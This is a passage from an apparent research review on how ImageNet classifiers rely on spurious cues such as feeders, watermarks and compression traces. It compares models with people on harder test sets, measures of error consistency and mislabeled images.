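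For a broader test, the researchers collected 75 pictures for each of 100 features, this time requiring only two of the four networks to give the wrong answer. They scored each classifier by how well it separated these pictures from real test pictures of the class. For hummingbirds, for example, the score is the chance that a real hummingbird picture gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a picture with only the feeder or the flowers. A perfect score is 1, and guessing at random would score 0.5. The average over the 100 features was 0.63 for the robust ResNet-50 they had audited and 0.80 for ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Networks first trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, scored about 0.89 to 0.92.

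The robust ResNet-50 scored low partly because it was used to help select the pictures. But networks that weren't used in the selection also misclassified them, so the features are not specific to one network. Most of these features probably come from the training pictures.

### A watermark that means "carton"

Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier work found, by clustering heat maps, that VGG16 relied on this writing. Many of the pictures also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner, but networks probably don't learn to use those, because standard preprocessing crops them out.

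In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested how widespread the reliance on the writing was by placing a transparent watermark over every validation picture. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times. The table gives results for four of the networks, in percentage points except for ordinary accuracy.

| | Ordinary top-1 (%) | Change with watermark | Change in average "carton" probability | Change in accuracy on cartons |
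|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5 | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14 | 88.5 | −3.1 | +0.35 | +18 |

The last column is the best evidence that networks associate the watermark with cartons, because writing over a picture would otherwise make the object harder to recognise. ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the cartons without the watermark and 88% with it. Its large loss of accuracy across all classes is weaker evidence, because accuracy fell by almost 27 points while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by less than eight. Most of the new errors were therefore probably wrong answers other than "carton", perhaps because the writing covered part of the object.

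CLIP can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet's labels, but Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on pictures of cartons in LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP. Adding more data from the web can therefore leave the same shortcut in the training set.

This shortcut did not raise any network's ImageNet score, because none of the validation pictures of cartons has the watermark. It may have lowered the score, if networks learned less about cartons because they could rely on the watermark. An audit can therefore find a shortcut that does not contribute to a classifier's lead over people.

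### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues also tested whether methods for removing one shortcut affect others. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered pictures, including repainted ones and ones with new backgrounds. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent and its reliance on each cue in percentage points. Lower reliance is better.

| Last layer trained on | Top-1 | Loss with watermark | Gain on watermarked cartons | Loss on repainted pictures | Loss from a mismatched background |
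|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.39 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Repainted pictures | 75.94 | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Pictures with new backgrounds | 76.03 | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Pictures with added watermarks | 76.32 | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| All three, with separate last layers | 76.25 | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Training on repainted pictures reduced the reliance on texture but raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points. The paper suggests that repainting leaves the writing in place or makes it stand out more. The increase is small, though, since ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class and six points is therefore three pictures of cartons. Reliance on backgrounds changed by only half a point.

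The effect was much larger in an artificial task. Li and colleagues pasted cars onto pictures of cities or countryside, added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and had a network name the type of car. In training, the background and the second object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. A network trained in the usual way lost 15.4 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading and 11.0 when only the second object was. After the training pictures were rebalanced so that the second object no longer predicted the type of car, that object had no effect, but the loss from a misleading background grew to 60.2 points.

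The network in the last row of the table has a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and another layer that sets how much weight each one gets. This design reduced reliance on every measured shortcut at once and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.14 points. But researchers have to know which shortcuts to remove, so they need an audit or a good guess.

### Where people and networks look

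In an audit of this kind, people judge features that a network uses. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from the features people consider important. It uses records of two online games in which a player reveals parts of an ImageNet picture for a partner to recognise. The partner is a VGG16 network in the larger game, which covers 196,499 pictures, and another person in the smaller one, which covers 200.

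For 84 networks, the researchers calculated how much the network's answer would change if each pixel changed slightly, and compared the resulting heat map with the map of places that people had revealed. They measured agreement by rank correlation and divided it by the agreement between two groups of people (0.66). DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate of the 84 (85.8% top-1) but reached only 22% agreement, no better than a BagNet that processes patches of 33 × 33 pixels and has an accuracy of 63%.

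People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks used more of the surroundings. Annotators had become more willing to accept accurate models' answers, so a network can apparently use features that people would not choose and still reach answers that people accept.

The result depends on how well both kinds of map show what an observer uses. The players revealed what they thought would help a partner, which may differ from what they use themselves. The network maps have the usual weaknesses of heat maps. An average of the human maps, which mostly favours the middle of the picture, matched people's choices for individual pictures at least as well as half of the 84 networks did. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies on something unrelated to the object.

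In a second experiment, which did not depend on heat maps, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with only part of the important area visible. People had 550 milliseconds to say whether each one contained an animal. The researchers then compared how quickly people and networks improved as more of the area became visible. Again, the more accurate networks were less similar to people, and the BagNet was the most similar. This supports the trade-off, though quickly deciding whether a picture contains an animal is far easier than naming a breed.

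The trade-off between accuracy and attending to the regions people choose can be avoided, at least in the four network designs the researchers retrained, none of which was among the largest of the time. When they trained a vision transformer to match both the labels and the human maps, its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its top-1 accuracy rose by 4 points. It also became more similar to people in the hurried task, for which it had received no special training.

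*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the trade-off again using the same human datasets, so it is not an independent confirmation. Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the trade-off equally likely. The best networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

### Traces of the camera

The audits by human labellers would miss the traces that cameras and image compression leave in a picture, because people cannot see them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues investigated in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) whether these traces correlate with particular classes and whether networks use them. They looked at two settings of JPEG compression, which shrinks files by discarding fine detail and storing colour more coarsely.

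The link between these settings and the class, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), was only 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger collection were also more sensitive to the traces, though their training differed in minor ways too.

To test the cause, the researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of the training pictures with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. The larger this share, the more a ResNet-50 relied on compression. It did better on test pictures compressed by the same scheme, but worse on the original test pictures when the share was large. It also became more sensitive to other traces, such as those left by resizing. A classifier can therefore raise its score by using a signal that people would hardly notice,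 as long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures.

The natural link in ImageNet is far weaker than most of the artificial ones. When the researchers trained the network on randomly recompressed pictures, its internal description of a picture contained less information about the compression than after ordinary training. They take this as evidence that the original link had an effect. But random recompression also trains a network to ignore compression, just as random cropping trains it to ignore position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the link.

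A network can also detect a trace without using it much. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the early layers carried clear information about compression, but the deeper layers carried less. When the link was strong, the information remained in the deeper layers too.

Stojnić and colleagues made already trained networks less sensitive to compression settings by adding a layer trained to hide those settings. The networks also became less sensitive to resizing and camera model. The researchers say this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that removing one shortcut strengthens others. The two results may be compatible, because compression and resizing both alter fine detail, so one remedy can work on both, while a watermark and a background have little in common.

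### How much accuracy could these features explain?

None of these audits directly measures the share of ImageNet accuracy that comes from spurious features. The closest is a repair that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. Whenever one of the 322 spurious components raises the score of its class, the repair subtracts its contribution:

new score_k(x) = score_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0),

where α_l(x) is the contribution of spurious component l. For other networks, they first searched for the direction in the last layer that best matched each component. The table shows the effect on ordinary accuracy and on the test with feature-only pictures, where 1 is perfect.

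| | Top-1 before (%) | Top-1 after (%) | Feature-only test before | Feature-only test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on the larger ImageNet | 86.0 | 85.9 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA | 89.8 | 89.8 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The robust ResNet-50 lost 0.6 points, about 1% of its correct answers. Some of these answers had been right only because of the spurious feature. For example, in several test pictures of the classes "puck" and "balance beam", the object is not visible after cropping. The more accurate networks lost 0.1 points or less, far less than the 1.2 points by which Greedy Soups led the best human labeller in 2022.

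These losses probably underestimate what the features contribute, because the repair removes only part of the problem. On the feature-only pictures, it closed about a third of the robust ResNet-50's gap to a perfect score and less than a tenth of ConvNeXt-L's. A network can also replace a lost cue with one the auditors did not find.

Neuhaus and colleagues found spurious features in 23% of the classes. In one of these, "hummingbird", about 30% of the pictures show at least part of a feeder. If the other classes were similar, spurious features would appear in roughly 0.23 × 0.30 ≈ 7% of all pictures. They would decide the answer in only some of those, because the bird is usually visible too. The true figure could be higher or lower, since feeders may not be typical.

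Other ways of reducing shortcuts also had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The network with separate last layers lost 0.14 points, and the layer that hid compression settings either left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. But small average losses could matter for the comparison with people, who do worse than the classifiers mainly in a few classes. If an overall loss of 0.1 points came entirely from the 118 dog classes, accuracy on dogs would fall by about 0.8 points.

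## People and models compared on unfamiliar images

Testing a classifier on new photographs can reveal that it relies on cues nobody has identified, whereas an audit can find only cues that someone recognises as suspicious. If the classifier relies on a correlation peculiar to ImageNet, it should lose accuracy on images where that correlation is weaker, while people who never learned the correlation should not. If people lose accuracy too, the new images may simply be harder.

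### A second set of ImageNet photographs

The mildest test of this kind is ImageNetV2. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make it as similar to the original validation set as they could. The trained labellers of 2020 scored about as well on it as on the original images.

1. They collected candidates for each class from the photo-sharing site Flickr, following ImageNet's original search procedure and using only pictures uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's.
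2. Workers on Mechanical Turk followed the original instructions and marked the candidates that showed the class. The share of workers who mark a picture is its selection frequency.
3. The team chose 10,000 pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they aimed for the same share among the new ones.

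Every classifier tested did worse on the new pictures, most by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for four of them.

| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Recht and colleagues considered three causes. Chance could account for about one point, given 10,000 pictures. Researchers might also have tuned their models to the original validation images over the years, but then later models should have lost more than earlier ones. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

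new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. That left a difference between the two sets of images. When the team kept only the candidates that workers had found easiest to confirm, the models almost exactly recovered their original accuracy.

ImageNetV2 is a weak test for shortcuts because its images came from the same kind of source as ImageNet's, by the same procedure. In the new Flickr photos, anglers still hold up their tench and feeders still appear with hummingbirds. A classifier that relies on such cues can keep using them.

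### Why the new photographs were harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces most of the loss in accuracy to how selection frequencies were matched. A handful of workers can give only an estimate of how often people in general would confirm a label, and errors in that estimate affect raw search results differently from images that ImageNet's makers had already filtered.

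Invented figures show why. Suppose people in general would confirm the label of a clear picture 90% of the time and of a doubtful one 60% of the time. A quarter of the raw pool is clear, compared with three quarters of the filtered collection. Ten workers look at each picture, and the researchers match pictures that eight of them marked. The chance of exactly eight marks is 19.4% for a clear picture and 12.1% for a doubtful one, so

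raw pool: P(clear | 8 marks) = 0.25 × 0.194 / (0.25 × 0.194 + 0.75 × 0.121) ≈ 35%

filtered collection: P(clear | 8 marks) = 0.75 × 0.194 / (0.75 × 0.194 + 0.25 × 0.121) ≈ 83%

Both groups have the same measured frequency of 80%, but the true average is about 70% in the first and 85% in the second. A new test set made this way contains more doubtful pictures than the original without anyone noticing. The paper estimates that after correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points that models lost on average remain unexplained.

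That seems to conflict with the trained labellers' steady scores, possibly because selection frequency measures how readily untrained workers confirm a label. These workers may hesitate over a rare terrier that a trained labeller can name, and they should hesitate over a picture whose label is wrong. The models still typically lost 5 to 8 points under multi-label scoring, which removes the effect of many wrong labels. Some of that loss appears to come from the models rather than the pictures, but this result doesn't show whether the models relied on shortcuts or were just less accurate on unclear views.

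### Photographs that break the usual patterns

Barbu and colleagues designed ObjectNet, presented in 2019, to break common correlations. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which background, rotation and viewpoint to use, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The photographers knew what each object was, so the labels did not depend on a search engine. Classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

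Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They kept pictures that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, and people then selected those with one clear object. Because of this selection, ResNet-50's near-zero score doesn't measure how often it fails on ordinary photographs. But DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, also scored only about 2%, so networks trained on ImageNet share many of their weaknesses.

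Later models recovered most of the loss. In its 2021 paper on CLIP, OpenAI compared the model with a ResNet-101 of equal accuracy on ImageNet. Google reported even higher scores in its 2022 paper on CoCa, another model trained on pictures and text. The table gives rounded top-1 accuracy in percent.

| | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76 | 33 | 3 |
| CLIP | 76 | 72 | 77 |
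| CoCa | 86 | 83 | 90 |

ResNet-101 and CLIP have the same ImageNet score but perform very differently on images with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The ObjectNet result is the fairer comparison because nobody selected its images to make a ResNet fail. These scores are several years old, and the best models of 2026 probably do better.

ImageNet's own validation set also includes 410 single-label pictures in which the object is a toy, drawing or other imitation, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. EfficientNetV2's accuracy was 9.8 points lower on these than on single-label pictures overall, compared with drops of 4.2 points for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. With so few pictures, the drops for EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 are too close to rank, but EVA-02 was more accurate on the imitations (87%) than GPT-5.4 (76%).

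### Wrong labels in the harder test sets

A classifier also scores badly on a test set if the labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates how common wrong labels are with GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant, two models whose errors have little in common. It first measures how often an answer shared by both models is wrong on ImageNet's validation images, according to the new labels. It then measures how often a shared answer differs from the label in other test sets, and attributes the excess over the ImageNet rate to wrong labels.

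| | Pictures | Pictures with a shared answer | Shared answer differs from label (%) | Expected from ImageNet (%) | Estimated wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15 | 4.74 | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80 | 2.57 | 433 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96 | 5.30 | 436 |

For ImageNet-A, the estimate is (14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433 mislabeled images, or 5.8% of the set. The method assumes that the two models agree on a wrong answer no more often than they do on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, because two models that share a shortcut would give the same wrong answer when it fails, and the method would count the image as mislabeled.

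Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined what happens when researchers build a test from pictures that models get wrong. A picture with a wrong label is likely to pass such a selection, since a model that names the object correctly still counts as failing. Guo ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the 50,000 validation images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. By the ReImageNet labels, 61% of these had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The share follows from

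θ = π × c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of pictures that pass the selection, and c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that pass. Here f is 3.8%, which makes c about 21%, while fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled pictures passed. It also means that for about four in five wrong labels, at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the wrong label as its answer.

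Only 11% of the surviving pictures were the kind a hard test is meant to contain, where the picture shows a single, correctly labelled object and no model named anything present. Similarly, all 66 classifiers missed 726 pictures in ImageNetV2, and an independent human relabelling found that 67% of these had wrong labels.

ImageNet-A seems to have largely avoided this problem, perhaps because people chose its pictures by hand after the selection. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, checked 200 of its images and could decide on 140. Of those, 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5–16%). Two language models acting as judges found only one of these errors. If the 10% figure is right, a model could score above about 90% only by repeating some of the wrong labels. CoCa reached that score in 2022, so ImageNet-A may no longer show much difference between the best models.

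The problem is worse in ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 pictures that CLIP misclassified in every one of 324 crops. About half come from ImageNet's validation set, and Guo found that none of the labels the benchmark accepts was correct for 32% of those with a clear verdict. Scoring answers by the objects actually present raised the best model's accuracy by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26% of its supposed errors and lost it for 13% of its supposed successes, where its answer matched a label for something the annotators could not find in the picture.

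### Distorted pictures

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by distorting ordinary photographs that have reliable labels, since the distortion doesn't change the right answer. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with 52 networks on 17 kinds of altered pictures in 16 broad categories. The alterations included noise, loss of contrast, sketches, silhouettes and cue conflicts. Earlier studies found that people did far better than models on distorted pictures, but by 2021 the best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 kinds. Models trained on very large collections did especially well.

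Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argued that such results no longer measure how models cope with the unfamiliar. The web dataset LAION already contains blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. They therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur online, each with five levels of strength:

- Mosaic: replace each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
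- Vertical lines: redraw the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Glitched: shift parts of the picture sideways and displace its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard: brighten and darken alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes: cover the picture with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers: paste on hundreds of small patches from other photographs.

Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and tool. They had two and a half seconds to look at each picture, compared with a fifth of a second in the 2021 tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

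| | All six | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA-02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
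| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |

EVA-G, the best of the models, beat the best human score by 12 percentage points overall. Each student apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the best human score combines the top scores of different people, which makes EVA-G's lead more impressive. But the lead came entirely from three of the six distortions, on which EVA-G averaged 77% and the best people 47%. On the other three, which were mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, EVA-G averaged 58% and the best people 64%.

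That pattern matters for shortcuts because the shapes and stickers hide most of the object, about 62–66% of it at the weakest level and over 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that some models answer from whatever background remains visible. If so, part of the models' advantage over people would come from what others call a shortcut. But Li and colleagues didn't test this by changing the backgrounds, and they mention another possible reason, which is that EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, good practice for recognising mostly hidden objects. Guessing from the background is also sensible when almost none of the object is visible.

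The result on the luminance checkerboard is harder to attribute to a shortcut. The images keep their outlines and most of their details, and the models seem better than people at discounting the changes in brightness.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 54.1% and 50.2%, were the newest general models in the comparison. Models from 2026 are much more capable in other respects, but it is unclear how they would do on LAION-C. People also have strengths that these distortions don't test, such as the one reported in *Humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, given enough time* (Ollikka and colleagues, 2024).

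### Fewer shortcuts or familiar tests?

Models trained on web pictures do much better than ImageNet-trained ones on nearly all of these tests. The variety of web pictures may teach a model better rules, because a shortcut that works on some of these pictures fails on others. Or the training set may contain so many sketches, blurred photographs and odd viewpoints that the test images are no longer unfamiliar.

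Li and colleagues show that a model can become much more accurate on distorted images just by training on them. They took a large transformer pretrained on web pictures and trained it further on ImageNet photographs with the six LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed. A model that had seen enough blur in training could score highly on blurred pictures for the same reason.

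They also give evidence that the older tests are familiar. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION is about 40 units from ImageNet-C, the usual set of damaged ImageNet photographs, and about 70 from LAION-C. The measure uses features from a CLIP-trained network, so it reflects differences that such a network detects, not how strange the pictures would look to people.

Web training seems to produce less brittle rules than ImageNet training does, though some of the gain on older tests probably comes from having seen similar pictures. In *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the web pictures most similar to several test sets and trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP lost accuracy on some of the tests but remained far better overall than ordinary ImageNet models. EVA-G's 67.5% on distortions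 invented after its training also suggests that familiarity doesn't explain the whole gain.

More data from the web cannot remove a correlation that the web itself contains, such as the watermark on cartons.

### Do people and models miss the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still get different pictures wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to measure this. It asks how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong than their accuracies alone would produce. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent observers would agree in this sense on a share

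p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the pictures. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the observed agreement p_obs with this:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Two observers who are each right on 90% of 1,000 pictures would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Each misses 100 pictures, and the table shows how many of these they both miss at different levels of agreement.

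| Observed agreement | Misses in common, out of 100 each | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10 | 0 |
| 85% | 25 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 75 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 |

An agreement of 85% sounds high, but three quarters of each observer's misses are pictures that the other got right.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, if their results on the rest were independent. Copying on 17% of pictures would produce a κ of 0.17.

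On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's figure, though the main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people. But only one person saw each distorted picture, so the study could not measure κ between two people. If that were also only 0.45 on pictures this difficult, the model with the highest κ would agree with people as much as people agree with each other.

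In the 2021 tests by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, several people classified each picture. People were more consistent with one another than any model was with people, and a version of CLIP came closest. Klein and colleagues recalculated these results with confidence intervals and confirmed the gap between people and models, but most differences between one model and the next were within the margin of error. With 400 pictures, the 95% interval for a single κ, the measure of consistency, is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines that the tests were meant to detect. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, because observers who make few errors provide little data for calculating κ.

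### Unequal accuracy lowers consistency

κ corrects for the agreement that two accuracies produce by chance, but it does not remove their influence. Suppose a person gets 90% of the pictures right and a model 60%. Even if the model missed every picture that the person missed, it would have to miss another 30% alone, so they could agree on at most 70%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, and therefore

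κ ≤ (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29.

A κ of 0.25 would then look low but be close to the maximum. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) derive a general upper limit on κ that depends only on the accuracy difference d: κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). They re-examined older results on edge drawings and found that κ was low where the accuracy gap was large. They argue that this partly explains why models seemed so unlike people, and why models trained on more data, which are more accurate on altered pictures, seemed more human-like.

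On LAION-C, the accuracy gap can explain only part of the low κ between the students and EVA-G, the strongest model. EVA-G averaged 67.5% and the students 47.0%, which would allow a κ of up to about 0.60, well above any value in the study. For ResNet-50, which averaged 19.9%, the limit is about 0.44.

Qian and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy in this way. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they use an observer's internal activity to estimate how strongly each picture points to one or the other, then correlate these strengths between two observers. Because this requires brain recordings, they used two macaque monkeys, with 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 ImageNet-trained networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar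 to the monkeys, and neither training on larger collections nor adversarial training increased the similarity.

So networks and primates still differ when accuracy gaps no longer distort the measure. But the study recorded only two monkeys, and they were passively viewing pictures rather than choosing labels. It is also unclear whether the result in macaques holds for people.

### Errors at matched difficulty

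Another way to make the comparison fairer is to group distorted pictures by how difficult they are for people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did this with the 2021 data. For each distortion at each strength, they calculated

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

where l_d and l_u are people's average accuracy on the distorted and undistorted pictures, converted to log-odds, and s_u is the spread between people on the undistorted ones. The scores fell into four groups, from hardly harder than normal to impossible. In the hardest group people were only guessing, so the researchers left it out of the model comparison.

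The researchers then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same pictures. They measured agreement as the average of κ and a second measure, how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Models trained on pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were more human-like than transformers on moderately difficult pictures, but less so on very difficult ones. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

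The ranking therefore depends on which pictures researchers choose, and an average over all distortions can hide that. But choosing pictures that are equally hard for people doesn't make them equally hard for models. Convolutional networks do badly on some of the hardest pictures, and their κ there falls close to zero partly because of the accuracy gap. Xu and colleagues also used the same human answers as the 2021 study, with four people for each distortion and strength, so their work analyzes that gap more closely but doesn't independently confirm it.

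### What different mistakes show

If a person and a model have similar accuracy but misclassify different images, they must differ in what they know or in what they respond to. A shortcut could explain this, but so could practice. A labeller who has studied terriers and one who has studied beetles would also have a low κ, even if neither used a shortcut. The luminance checkerboard suggests a third explanation, that a model may tolerate a disturbance that confuses human eyes.

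A classifier that makes mistakes similar to people's may still rely on shortcuts. Someone who glances at a blurred animal in a pasture may say "cow" because of the grass, as a classifier might, and both will be wrong if the animal is a horse.

Wrong labels can make two observers look alike even when their real mistakes are independent. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, and each observer names 95% of the other pictures correctly. If neither repeats a wrong label, both are marked wrong on that 10%. Each then has an official accuracy of 85.5%, they are both marked right or both marked wrong on 91.5% of the pictures, and κ is about 0.66. If one observer is a person and the other is a classifier that has learned to repeat wrong labels, the classifier is marked right where the person is marked wrong, which lowers κ. Error consistency on ImageNet's official labels therefore mixes differences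 in vision with differences in how closely each observer follows the labels. LAION-C should have less of this problem, because its makers checked the pictures by hand and used only 16 broad categories.

The specific wrong answer a classifier gives is often more informative than the fact that it was wrong. Mistaking one small bird for another is an error a person might make. But if a classifier labels a bee on a feeder "hummingbird", it may be relying on the feeder, which researchers can check by removing the feeder from the image.

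## What should count as correct classification

Removing the feeder from a photograph can show that a classifier relied on it to answer "hummingbird", but not whether an answer reached that way should count as correct. There are at least five standards in use:

1. The answer matches the official label.
2. Informed people would accept the answer on reflection.
3. The classifier uses the features that people use.
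4. The classifier uses features that keep predicting the class when circumstances change.
5. The classifier does well at the job people want it for.

Papers on shortcuts often don't state what standard they use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined why 287 papers objected to spurious correlations. Some papers gave several reasons. In 126 papers (44%), an objection was that the correlation would not hold in new data; in 104 (36%), that it was irrelevant to the task; in 80 (28%), that it could cause harm; and in 53 (18%), that a person would not use it. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition, although statisticians call a correlation spurious precisely when it is not causal.

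### Judging the answer

ImageNet's makers fixed the official labels before anyone trained a classifier on them, so nobody can bend them in favour of a particular model. The drawback is that a classifier can lose points by being right. Imagine one that always names something actually in the picture and chooses at random when several of the 1,000 classes fit. By the ReImageNet labels of 2026, 48,114 validation images have at least one valid label. The official label is the only valid one on 28,685 of them and one of several on 15,279. The imaginary classifier would match the official label on all of the 28,685 but on at most half of the 15,279, so its official accuracy would be at most

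(28,685 + 15,279 / 2) / 48,114 ≈ 75%.

EVA-02 scores 91%. By the official labels, a classifier that makes mistakes is therefore 16 points ahead of one that makes none.

Counting a label as correct if informed people would accept it avoids this problem. An expert can then overrule a label that came from a search query, as when a biologist identified ImageNet's "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder from Utah. But it is unclear how informed the people must be and how long they should reflect. When annotators rechecked disputed corrections to ImageNet's labels, they rejected about half of the replacements. Reflection also can't settle whether the white cream in a photograph is sunscreen or body paint. People may need evidence from outside the picture, such as the snake's location. In that case they are trying to find out what the object really is, and their agreement is only a sign that they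 are right.

### Judging the features

The best argument for requiring classifiers to use human features is that people recognise objects in drawings, in fog and from odd angles. A classifier that used the same features might do so too, and its users could predict its mistakes better. But people differ. Bell and Wang point out that most research on human perception has tested people from Western, industrialised societies, and that some findings change substantially elsewhere. Dog breeders probably look at different parts of a terrier than other people do. The requirement also seems to conflict with the aim of outperforming people, though not completely, since a machine could measure the same ear more precisely than a breeder can.

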